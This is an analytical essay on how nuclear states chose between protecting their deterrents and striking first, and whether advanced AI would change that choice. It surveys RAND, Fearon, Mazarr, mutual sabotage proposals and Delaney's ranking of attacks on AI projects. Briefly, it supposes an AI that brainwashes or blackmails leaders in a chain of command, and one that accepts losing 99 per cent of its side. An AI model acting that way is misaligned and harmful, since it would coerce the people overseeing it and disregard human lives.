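# Protecting the deterrent or striking first: how nuclear states answered fears of being disarmed, and whether AI would change the answer

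## The choice between hedging and striking

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It depends on the attacker believing that enough of the defender's weapons would survive a first strike to do terrible damage in return. When a rival acquires something that puts that retaliation in doubt, such as a more accurate missile or a better missile defence, the threatened state can attack the rival before the danger grows, or it can hedge by protecting, dispersing, enlarging or automating its own forces. Survivability investment is the part of hedging that buys forces and command systems able to outlast an attack.

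The United States faced a version of this choice after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Soviet Union as accurate American missiles arrived in Europe in the early 1980s, and China from the 1990s on, as American precision weapons and missile defences improved. All three spent heavily on hedges rather than start a war. Analysts now disagree about whether states would show the same restraint if a rival's new capability were advanced AI.

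### Why states fear counterforce

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, sets out the two main arguments that American supporters of counterforce made during the Cold War. First, they argued that a threat to hit Soviet missiles was more believable than a threat to destroy Soviet cities, because it might not bring all-out retaliation on American cities. Second, if war came anyway, any missiles destroyed in their silos could not hit the United States.

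To the other side, the same weapons look like preparation for a first strike. If a state's missiles would probably not survive an attack, its leaders have a reason to launch them early in a crisis, before the enemy's warheads arrive. The enemy can foresee this, which gives it a reason to fire earlier still, even if neither side wants a war. RAND describes this as a "use them or lose them" situation, and considers it worst where the counterforce weapons are easy to destroy.

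Even a large arsenal does not remove the risk of being disarmed, and a small one can be nearly worthless. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued against the view that a few hydrogen bombs would deter anybody. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter assumed that the ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to stand just outside the lip of a bomb crater, and still estimated a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million. Any bombers already in the air would have to get past an alert air defence, and would do little damage compared with what Russia had suffered in earlier wars.

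A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. How complete it must be depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. Wohlstetter worried that Soviet leaders might tolerate retaliation with a few bombs. Half a century later, RAND thought that for American decision-makers, destroying all of a nuclear-armed target's weapons was likely to be the minimum requirement.

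Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea is the standard example. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime
2. survive the attack
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it
4. reach enemy territory
5. get through the enemy's active defences
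6. destroy the target in spite of shelters or evacuation

Failure at most of these would lose a force some of its weapons, but failure at the third can make all of them unusable, because crews who receive no orders will not launch even intact missiles.

That makes the third hurdle a target in its own right. Decapitation means destroying leaders and communications so that surviving weapons receive no order to fire. An example would be a strike on the bunkers around Moscow while Soviet submarines waited at sea for a message. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that disabling a command system works only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored contact.

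### Fighting sooner and striking first

Preventive war is war begun because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later, though no attack is imminent. RAND cites the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a recent example. Pre-emption is striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to attack, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. A government considering pre-emption may have hours or days to decide, and mainly needs to know what the enemy is doing at that moment. A government considering preventive war has longer to think but must guess the rival's capabilities and intentions years ahead. International lawyers have traditionally accepted genuine pre-emption as a possible form of self-defence and treated most preventive attacks as aggression.

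Preventive war has been more common than pre-emption. RAND lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 in which a preventive motive was a key cause, including Germany's war against Russia in 1914 and Japan's against the United States in 1941. For pre-emption, it cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three clear cases since 1815. The outbreak of war in 1914 is on both lists because German planners feared Russia's long-term growth and believed they had to mobilise faster than Russia that summer.

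Great powers have gone to war from preventive motives, but the last of the eight wars began in 1941, before any state had a nuclear weapon. Even before nuclear weapons existed, states often passed up good opportunities to strike. RAND reports crisis historian Richard Ned Lebow's argument that Germany had better chances against Russia well before 1914 and did not take them, partly because of domestic politics and partly out of concern for its reputation.

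Hedging can also make a crisis more dangerous. One cheap way to protect missiles is launch on warning, firing them after an incoming attack is detected but before it lands. Adopting this policy is not an attack, but it means a false alarm could start the war the policy was meant to deter.

### The three cases compared

The table compares the cases. The last row shows whether the state that felt threatened could have disarmed its rival instead of hedging.

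| | United States | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1949–1954 | About 1979–1985 | 1990s to the present |
| Fear | Loss of the atomic monopoly, then of a safe lead | Accurate American missiles that could destroy leaders and command posts within minutes | Precision weapons that could destroy a small arsenal, and missile defences that could stop what was left |
| Stronger side | United States | Rough parity in numbers, with the United States ahead in accuracy | United States, by a wide margin |
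| What the threatened state bought | More atomic bombs, the hydrogen bomb, bombers, conventional rearmament, air defence and warning | Mobile missiles, deep bunkers and Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for passing on launch orders | Mobile missiles, missile submarines, then fields of new silos |
| Disarming strike on the rival available? | Possibly, for a few years, at the price of a general war in Europe | No | No |

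From 1949 to 1954, the United States feared losing an advantage. It would still be able to devastate the Soviet Union, but it would no longer be safe from a similar attack. The Soviet Union in the 1980s, and later China, feared losing the ability to retaliate at all, which gave them a stronger motive to strike first. But they had less opportunity to do so than the United States had, because a state that doubts it could retaliate usually faces a rival with better weapons and is badly placed to disarm it.

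The opportunity had closed by the time of the Soviet case. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, a Princeton dissertation drawing on American and Soviet archival evidence, Milne (2017) concludes that the technical basis for a durable balance between the superpowers was in place by the early to mid 1960s. Each could by then survive an attack and retaliate. But Milne found no settled belief on either side that this balance would last, and both kept looking for a way to escape it through new weapons or new strategy. Soviet fear of decapitation in the 1980s therefore arose when the country already had a retaliatory force that was, on paper, very hard to eliminate.

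China's position was weaker. Milne also modelled an exchange between American forces and the Chinese forces expected in 2018. Each country was vulnerable to the other, but the American arsenal was so much larger that the United States might still have been able to reduce its own risk under certain conditions. Experts and former officials on both sides generally told Milne that vulnerability was mutual for now, and they were not sure it would stay so. Chinese planners could reasonably worry about that, but they had no prospect of destroying the American arsenal, much of which was on submarines.

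Neither the Soviet Union nor China could have struck first and succeeded, so their restraint is weak evidence about what states do when they have that option. Their behavior is much better evidence about how frightened states spend their money. Conclusions about striking therefore rest mostly on the American case.

### The cost of each course

RAND reduces the decision to two considerations. One is how certain it is that the enemy will attack if left alone, and the other is how much better off the state would be if it struck first than if it waited for the blow. Both have to be high. If there is only an even chance that the enemy means to attack, a first strike is as likely to make things worse as to make them better, since it throws away a peace that might have held. A short sum shows how these considerations trade off:

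Cost of striking = C + (1 − q)R

Cost of hedging = h + pL

Here q is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, R is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and C is the total of the other harms from attacking, including the fighting itself, lost allies, and condemnation at home and abroad. For hedging, h is the cost of the hedge, p is the chance that it fails and the rival exploits the failure, and L is the loss if that happens. R, C, h and L are in the same arbitrary units. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates for any real case.

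If C = 5, q = 0.9 and R = 100, the expected loss from striking is 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 15. If h = 2, p = 0.05 and L = 100, the expected loss from hedging is 2 + 0.05 × 100, or 7, so hedging is the better choice even though a strike would work nine times in ten. If p rises to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the expected loss from hedging rises to 22 and striking becomes the better choice.

The switch from hedging to striking comes at a low threshold, p = 0.13. A state's estimate of p is the chance that its defences fail multiplied by the chance that its rival takes advantage. If it put these at 40 and 50 per cent, p would be 0.2, already past the threshold. A government can therefore persuade itself to strike by growing more pessimistic about either its engineering or its enemy's intentions, even if its view of the other stays the same.

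A strike has to be very reliable to be a better choice than a good hedge. If the hedge has a 5 percent chance of failing (p = 0.05), striking has the lower expected loss only when its chance of success, q, is above 0.98. The Soviet Union and China were roughly in the position where q is zero. In that case the loss from striking is 105, while the loss from hedging is at most 102 even if the hedge is certain to fail, so on these numbers striking is the worse choice however much a state fears being disarmed.

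These results depend mostly on retaliation. If R is cut from 100 to 5, as if the target had no nuclear weapons yet, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success has an expected loss of 5.5, lower than that of even the good hedge. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak fits that description better than any of the three cases.

The sum makes striking look better than it is in at least two ways. It counts success as permanent, but Iraq kept trying to build a bomb after Osirak, and RAND judged that permanently removing a state's nuclear threat would generally require replacing its government, usually by invasion. It also depends on q, which nobody can measure. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that a disarming strike would have to catch submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time, through thousands of uncertain steps and with no realistic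 rehearsal. If leaders believe q is 0.9 and it is really 0.6, the expected loss from striking is 45, not 15.

C may also be far too low. RAND found that moral revulsion at striking first was a leading factor in the decisions of Presidents Truman and Eisenhower, and that in October 1973 concern about the political consequences kept Israel from pre-empting an Egyptian attack, even though pre-empting offered considerable military advantages. Raising C from 5 to 20 brings the strike's loss to 30, compared with 22 for the poor hedge.

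A threatened state can also lower p. Suppose it triples its spending on the hedge, from 2 to 6, and this brings p back down from 0.2 to 0.05. Hedging then costs 11 and is again cheaper than striking at 15. But Karl Mueller, who led the *Striking First* study and wrote about protecting AI projects for Kreps and colleagues, observes that a defender pays most of the cost of protection up front, whether or not an attack ever comes. The defender also needs the money, and enough time to build the new forces before the rival can use its advantage.

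## The case that states will go on hedging

A strike on a nuclear-armed rival has to be very reliable to be a better choice than a good hedge. People who expect restraint to continue think advanced AI would do little to change that.

In the usual scenario, one country is approaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks) while a nuclear-armed rival lags behind. The rival fears that the leading country will soon be able to destroy its missiles on the ground or shoot them down in flight.

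Hedging has tended to cost less than the capability it answers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which warns that AI could upset this pattern, gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, a state can add 100 missiles for $100 million, and its rival must spend $1 billion to intercept them. If missile prices stayed the same, AI would have to make interception ten times cheaper for the two sides to spend the same amount. But a much richer rival might pay the difference, and many people expect AGI to make its owner much richer.

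### Why a disarming strike would stay a gamble

Fearon gives the fullest version of the argument in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He begins with the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To take that power away from a rival, the owner of an AGI would need either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon uses "AGI" for anything from present systems to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because he wants the argument to hold however capable AI becomes.

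Fearon accepts that AI can make great advances on well-defined problems such as chess and protein folding. A disarming strike is different because it happens once, against a particular enemy, and nobody can test it first. An AI running a national air traffic system could learn from its results every day, but one planning a nuclear strike would have only models and simulations, built on assumptions about things its makers could not observe. Its forecasts might be better than those of human planners, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were better or badly misleading.

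Suppose the defender has 100 weapons based separately, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. In the earlier example, a strike needed a 98 per cent chance of success to be a better choice than a good hedge, which here would require a 99.98 per cent chance against each weapon. If the defender doubles its force to 200, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance against each weapon has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all.

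This calculation assumes that the weapons survive or fail separately. A clever attacker would look for a weakness they share, such as a flaw in the command network, that could disable all 100 at once. Whether the deterrent survives therefore largely depends on whether the defender can remove such weaknesses.

### What the weaker side could do

Fearon suggests a defense against each possible threat. He says a state can guard against cyberattack by isolating its nuclear command systems from outside networks much more strictly than it does today. Some links must still use radio, and he suggests protecting those with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the senders and receivers hold.

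A defender can counter better sensors by adding decoys and making choices at random. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining enough sensor data to find every weapon may be beyond any computer. Random choices work because even a very intelligent system cannot predict a coin toss without detailed physical information it does not have. If a commander moves ten launchers among 100 shelters by drawing lots, an attacker who cannot see the moves has to hit all 100 shelters. The protection is weaker against an attacker who can watch the launchers travel, so decoys matter too.

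The weaker side has still more options against missile defence. It could build hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or stop relying on missiles altogether. Fearon points out that smugglers get large amounts of drugs across well-guarded borders, and asks why a state could not do the same with small nuclear devices. The weaker side could also release uncrewed submarines near an enemy's ports. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if AI made the oceans transparent.

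A state would not need AGI for most of this. Fearon's main example of a weak state protected by its arsenal is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. He argues that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and that the much larger American arsenal has not given Washington any noticeable power to make it stop building them. He reasons that if a larger economy and population do so little against North Korea, the economic growth that AGI might bring would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival either.

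North Korea is good evidence that a small arsenal can discourage invasion by much richer enemies. It is weaker evidence about disarming strikes, because nobody has attempted one there. Fearon mentions in a footnote that Seoul is dangerously exposed to conventional missiles from the North, so an attacker would have reason to hold back even if North Korea had no nuclear weapons.

His other precedent is closer to what he predicts. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range torpedo that is nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed. Worries about American missile defence, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, appear to have contributed to the project. Russia hedged by looking for a route that missile defences do not cover. But the United States left the treaty in 2002 and President Putin did not present Poseidon publicly until 2018, so the example offers little reassurance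 to a state that has only a few years to respond.

Fearon admits he has no answer to the scenario in which an AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people in its chain of command. He considers this fanciful, and doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

### A safer choice that may still be dangerous

Fearon thinks AI could improve the odds of a first strike against nuclear arsenals as states now base and operate them. He expects the threatened state to respond with more weapons and new kinds of weapons, and he says this arms racing could bring "dangers and heightened risks" on top of its cost.

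Several of Fearon's own remedies show how. If a state worries that an enemy will hijack its missiles in flight, it can program them in isolation and cut off all contact after launch. Fearon calls this dangerous and points to *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which an automatic retaliation system destroys the world. Hiding a nuclear device in a foreign port is also risky, because the host country might find it and conclude that an attack had begun, or a criminal group might find it first.

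Fearon guesses that a leader who believed AI had improved a first strike's chances of success would still be unlikely to plan one in cold blood, because few political aims would be worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. So the chance of nuclear war could rise even if states go on hedging, as he predicts.

### Restraint as a policy

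Several researchers at RAND have turned this outlook into advice for governments. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr later restated its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In his summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also couldn't be sure how far the other had got, since there is no obvious point at which AI progress becomes intolerable. Two governments watching each other for that point could easily misread what they saw, and the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

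Poor intelligence is a problem for hedging as well, because a state has to decide how much protection to buy and when. But a mistake in hedging is less serious than a mistaken strike. A government that builds too many mobile missiles because it overestimated its rival's AI can cut the programme later. If it bombed the rival's data centres because of the same mistake, it might start a needless war with a nuclear power.

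Rehman and colleagues also objected that a country which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked would be able to block the attack. This is in tension with Fearon's view that AI will not provide a nearly perfect defence, though both could be right, since stopping sabotage is a smaller task than stopping every nuclear warhead. But a state that was behind in AI and believed the objection would have a reason to attack early, which is the opposite of what Rehman and colleagues want.

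In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching on warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) mainly proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem harder to disable and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The plan aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

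On this account, much of the danger comes from what governments expect. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview with both men, Mueller warned against treating the competition as a race whose winner will inevitably dominate the world, and Frelinger spoke of "self-induced fears" about what AGI would bring. A government may take risks it would otherwise reject, such as attacking the leader, if it thinks coming second means permanent subjection rather than a setback it can recover from.

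Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. That history supports their general principle that an enemy gains less from striking something that can survive the blow, but it is less useful for judging how much protection would be enough. A few surviving submarines can still destroy an enemy's cities, so a nuclear force can lose most of its weapons and still deter. An AI industry that lost most of its data centres would have lost most of its value, and the surviving data centres could not retaliate by themselves. The country would therefore have to protect a much larger share of the industry, or rely on its ordinary military forces to punish the attacker.

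The cost is uncertain too. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that spare facilities, dispersal and extra security would slow AI development, and doubts the paper's claim that the strategy is relatively low-cost. Mueller himself had similarly argued in Kreps and colleagues that the more valuable a government thinks it is to reach AGI first, the more it will dislike protections that hold it back.

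### Mazarr's use of the Cold War

Mazarr puts more weight on promises and on the resilience of society as a whole. Under his plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress and would work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, so the United States would also gather better intelligence on AI programmes and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The plan centres on resilience, which includes dispersed and hardened AI facilities, stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and training for the public.

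Mazarr relies more on the Cold War precedent than Fearon's chapter does. He argues that guaranteed retaliation kept the nuclear peace, because neither superpower could strike first without being hit back. Plans for mutual sabotage would, in his view, reverse this by having each side constantly threaten to strike first. Resilience is meant to protect AI from attack, as hiding submarines protected nuclear forces.

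Mazarr acknowledges that both superpowers toyed with weapons and doctrines for escaping mutual vulnerability, but he says that senior leaders always recognised the futility of large-scale nuclear strikes. In his archival research, however, Milne found no settled belief on either side that the balance would last. The Cold War precedent shows that leaders held back while each side could retaliate, but not that they had accepted their vulnerability. It also provides little evidence of how they would behave if one side were visibly losing its ability to retaliate.

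### What would have to be true

The case for continued hedging depends on leaders believing that they cannot count on a strike to disarm a nuclear rival. Fearon gives good reasons why an honest adviser could never promise success, but a leader might ignore the adviser, or might trust a confident forecast from an AI that had been right about everything else. The lagging state's beliefs matter too. If it becomes convinced that the leading state will soon be able to disarm it, it may act even if the leading state never could. Mazarr accepts that perceptions count at least as much as reality. When he wrote, most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. That is reassuring, but their view could change quickly.

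States also have to hedge in time. Fearon notes that turning a new idea into a working military capability almost always takes time, because someone has to engineer it, manufacture it and train people to use it. This slows the AI leader as well as its rival. But he says that speed could matter for conventional missile forces, and that having time to adjust or access to the same AI would help the defender. For nuclear forces, he says only that the speed and effectiveness of countermeasures would depend on political and organisational circumstances.

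Mazarr's argument depends even more openly on states having time to respond. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, to reach some fields long before others, and to take years to produce manufactured goods and tested discoveries. A threatened state would then see dangers coming and could respond to them one at a time. He concedes that this could change if crossing a single profound threshold forced a government to face the possibility of strategic defeat.

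The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the opposite view. It argues that a nuclear deterrent only gives a state time to build more resilient forces, and that a state without an AI base comparable to its rival's will not build them fast enough. Suppose the laggard needs ten years to replace its submarines, and the leader needs five to learn how to track the old ones. Even if the new submarines worked perfectly, the old ones would be trackable for five years before they were replaced. The laggard could try to cover that gap with decoys, more patrols or smuggled weapons. It could also adopt launch on warning, which might take less time than building new submarines but would risk a launch on a false alarm.

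## The case that past restraint depended on conditions AI could remove

Past restraint is weak evidence of future restraint if the states that held back had no better option. On this view, the United States, the Soviet Union and China hedged because of four features of their situation:

1. No available strike was reliable enough to disarm the rival.
2. The threat grew slowly and in plain sight.
3. The threatened state had time to buy a hedge before the danger peaked.
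4. The thing it would have had to attack could hit back.

Striking first is risky when the attack might fail and the victim can retaliate. If the threat also develops slowly, a state has time to prepare, which makes hedging easier. The forum post *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that AI could change these kinds of conditions, because automating scientific research would speed up military technology too. In the worst case, there would be no peaceful arrangement left that every country had an interest in keeping.

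### A reliable disarming strike

*AI and ISR*, a forum post on AI and military surveillance, argues that the nuclear peace held because a disarming strike was close to impossible for most of the atomic age. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could change that by letting a state mass-produce systems that locate submarines and mobile launchers, along with missiles accurate enough to hit them. Even the sceptical interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* includes submarine tracking among the tasks AI could plausibly help with, though both guests expect physics and countermeasures to limit the gains.

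*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state with a large technological lead might be able to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, but that the outcome is too uncertain to justify the risk, a view Fearon shares. Decapitation alone would probably fail, because nuclear states keep backup commanders and communications.

The essay treats a combination of methods as a more serious possibility. Decapitation might stop the defender from giving orders for a few minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons. Missile defences would then have to stop only the missiles that survived. Suppose a strike destroys 90 of 100 single-warhead missiles, and the defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the other ten. On average one warhead gets through, and there is about a 35 per cent chance that none does. The attacker would do far better than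 with either method alone, but would still probably lose a city.

The country leading in AI would have these capabilities. The lagging country would be no better able to disarm the leader than before, but AI might give it something else to attack. If the danger comes from an AI system in a few large data centres, destroying them could delay that danger without attacking any missiles.

The laggard might do this even if its fear of being disarmed were mistaken. Fearon objects that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance. That uncertainty would restrain a careful attacker, but it might not reassure the target.

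### A slow and visible threat

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes the nuclear peace mostly to the slow pace of technological change, and less to deterrence theory and "dumb luck". Engineers reached the modern intercontinental missile through many separate advances, none big enough to overturn deterrence before the other side could respond. The essay contrasts this with a hypothetical in which the United States acquires a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relies on bombers and has no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to attack before the Soviet Union diversified its forces, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack first.

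No one can verify what Truman and Eisenhower would have done with a finished missile. It would have made a strike quicker and harder to stop, but it would not have removed the moral revulsion that helped to restrain them.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, applies a similar argument to AI. He warns of "preemptive war", meaning military action to stop a rival from developing or using an AI capability that would be an intolerable future threat. This is usually called preventive war. His examples are AI that could instantly neutralise a nuclear deterrent, AI that makes cyberattacks unstoppable, and a huge gap in economic growth. If a state thought its rival was close to either of the first two, he writes, the perceived imperative to strike first "could become overwhelming", even if the state's information was incomplete.

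Brundage accepts that the Cold War eventually reached a fairly stable balance. But the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, start military talks and agree on confidence-building measures. He argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it already does in the private sector. He also expects commercial and military competition to encourage worst-case assumptions, and points out that rival AI companies already distrust one another. The comparison is loose because a company that misjudges a competitor does not risk nuclear retaliation.

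Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. But he took no position on robotics, and new weapons still have to be manufactured, so the military threat could take years to arrive even if software changed within weeks. His argument could still hold despite this delay if leaders believe that the point of no return is close. He explains why they might want to launch a preventive war, but not how they would escape retaliation.

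AI is also harder to observe than missiles. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that outsiders can count missiles, while much of the important progress in AI is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters. When states cannot tell what a rival has, they tend to assume the worst, and striking early can look rational. Yet by her account the superpowers were also deeply uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Neither attacked the other's homeland, so restraint does not require a clear view of the threat.

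Some parts of AI development are fairly easy to see. Brundage notes that a few companies make most of the advanced chips, and that large computing clusters need a lot of construction and electricity. But a country can rent computing power abroad, and outsiders may not know what a cluster is used for or how good its algorithms are.

Speed and secrecy can also prevent an attack, because a government that doesn't notice a threat has no reason to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers how China might respond to an American project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). If progress is too fast, China may be taken by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He also reports that influential people in China seem more likely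 than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might miss its chance to hedge or attack. Preventive war is most likely when the threat is obvious but develops faster than the defences against it.

### Time to buy a hedge

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches different conclusions for different countries. It concludes that the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, even with a large lead in AI. China has fewer warheads than Russia or the United States and a less developed mix of missiles, submarines and bombers. But it has its own AI industry, which it could use to automate its factories, protect its leaders from AI-generated persuasion and develop new weapons. While an American first strike remained too uncertain to attempt, China could improve its forces, which would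 give it more time.

Russia is in nearly the opposite position. It has a large and varied arsenal but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI without help from a country such as China. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and conventional forces will become obsolete, leaving nuclear weapons as its only real source of influence. Political collapse might then disarm Russia, which a first strike could not do. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries, so the essay describes them as much easier to disarm or pressure.

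These judgments weaken the case for expecting China to attack. If Chinese leaders shared the essay's view of their prospects, they would have good reason to hedge. Russia might have more reason to attack an American AI project, as Delaney suggests, because it cannot otherwise compete. Its arsenal would still be useful against invasion, but more warheads would not stop its economy from falling behind.

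The leading country needs time as well. According to the essay, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because it could not know the launch site in advance. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, would take three years to build, an estimate the essay describes as optimistic. A rival could use those years to build more warheads. It could also treat the completion date as a deadline for sabotaging the system.

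Another way to hedge is to keep up in AI. Delaney suggests that China might expect to follow closely behind the United States, perhaps by stealing model weights, the numerical values that determine how a trained AI system behaves. If it succeeded, the gap might never grow large enough to justify an attack. But running the same models on far fewer chips might still leave China behind.

### A target that can hit back

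Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as both a forecast and a proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics of MAIM, starts from the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent geopolitical superiority. Capable states would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival, and the right stabilising measures could turn these threats into a system of deterrence.

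TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were about to build a superintelligence able to improve itself, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to an American project. The article compares this to the way the pursuit of nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to mutual deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that MAIM would invite conflict by arguing that building superintelligence creates the incentive to fight whether or not anyone adopts their plan.

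An AI project differs from an arsenal because data centres cannot fire back. An attacker can also start with something much smaller than a missile strike. Delaney ranks the options by severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- covert sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
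- high-altitude nuclear explosions that destroy electronics across the country

He expects China to be much less willing to use the later options than the earlier ones.

The owner of the data centres can still retaliate, however. Destroying a missile force would also destroy the victim's means of revenge, but a successful attack on an AI project leaves every nuclear weapon intact. The earlier sum therefore needs another term:

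Cost of sabotage = h + C + rR + (1 − q)pL

Here r is the chance that the victim retaliates, and q is now the chance that the sabotage stops the project. The other letters mean what they did before, and the attacker keeps its hedge in case the sabotage fails. With the poor hedge from the earlier example (h = 2, p = 0.2 and L = 100), hedging alone costs 22. If C = 5, R = 100, q = 0.6 and r = 0.02, sabotage costs 2 + 5 + 2 + 8 = 17, so it is the better choice. A disarming strike with the same 60 per cent chance of success would cost 45.

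The advantage disappears if r rises above 0.07. It also disappears if the hedge is good. When p is 0.05, the expected loss is 7 with hedging alone and at least 9 with sabotage, even if there is no chance of retaliation. Like the earlier calculation, this one treats success as permanent, whereas Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays American AI development by six months.

Delaney gives several reasons why China might hold back. AI infrastructure is closely tied to the American economy and armed forces, so an attack could seem more aggressive than China intended. Cyberattacks are already common, but missile strikes on civilian data centres would break existing norms. And because AI progress has no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous, as Mazarr also noted, the United States could advance in small steps that never quite provoked a response. But Delaney adds that vague limits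 can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and the uncertainty makes it more cautious. He estimates only about a one in four chance that China would fear disempowerment, attack and make the United States back down.

Retaliation also deters only attackers who care about the damage it would do to them. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI could accept losing 99 per cent of its own side because the surviving copies could rebuild. The author replied that a democratic United States would not attack China unless it was almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, but also worried that leaders could become less concerned about protecting civilians once automation meant the economy no longer needed civilians' work.

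MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Delaney says that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. This is the opposite of investing in survivability, and a government that also feared theft by criminals or terrorists would find it hard to justify.

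### Evidence for and against the conditions

The four conditions are hard to separate in the Soviet and Chinese cases, because neither state could disarm a rival that could destroy it in return. Better evidence comes from cases where one condition was missing and from the reasons leaders gave in private.

| Condition | Evidence that it explains restraint | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable disarming strike | Leaders wanted to attack but gave up the idea when planners predicted failure | Leaders refused even when planners predicted success |
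| Slow, visible threat | States came closest to attacking after sudden or hidden advances | Sudden advances led to new defences but no serious move towards war |
| Time to hedge | Protected forces entered service before the rival's new weapons did | States spent years without a working hedge and still held back |
| Target able to hit back | States attacked weapons programmes only when the owners had little means of retaliating | States also spared defenceless programmes, or attacked rivals that could retaliate heavily |

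Whether AI would remove these conditions is a separate question. If a state could reliably track submarines despite their countermeasures, a disarming strike would be more plausible, though this would not prove that one could succeed. If governments changed their defence plans as AI systems improved, that would suggest they could see the threat coming. The time needed to build new sensors and interceptors matters only relative to the time a rival needs to build decoys, launchers and warheads. The best early evidence about retaliation would be how governments respond to sabotage of their data centres. A state that ignored small attacks would invite larger ones. Moving AI training underground or spreading it across many sites would reduce what an attacker could gain.

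## Why the United States rejected preventive war, 1949–1954

Of the three countries, only the United States might have been able to disarm its rival, and its leaders left a long written record of why they did not try. The argument over preventive war began before the Soviet Union had a bomb and ended, at least in official policy, in the winter of 1954–55.

### Striking first as an idea

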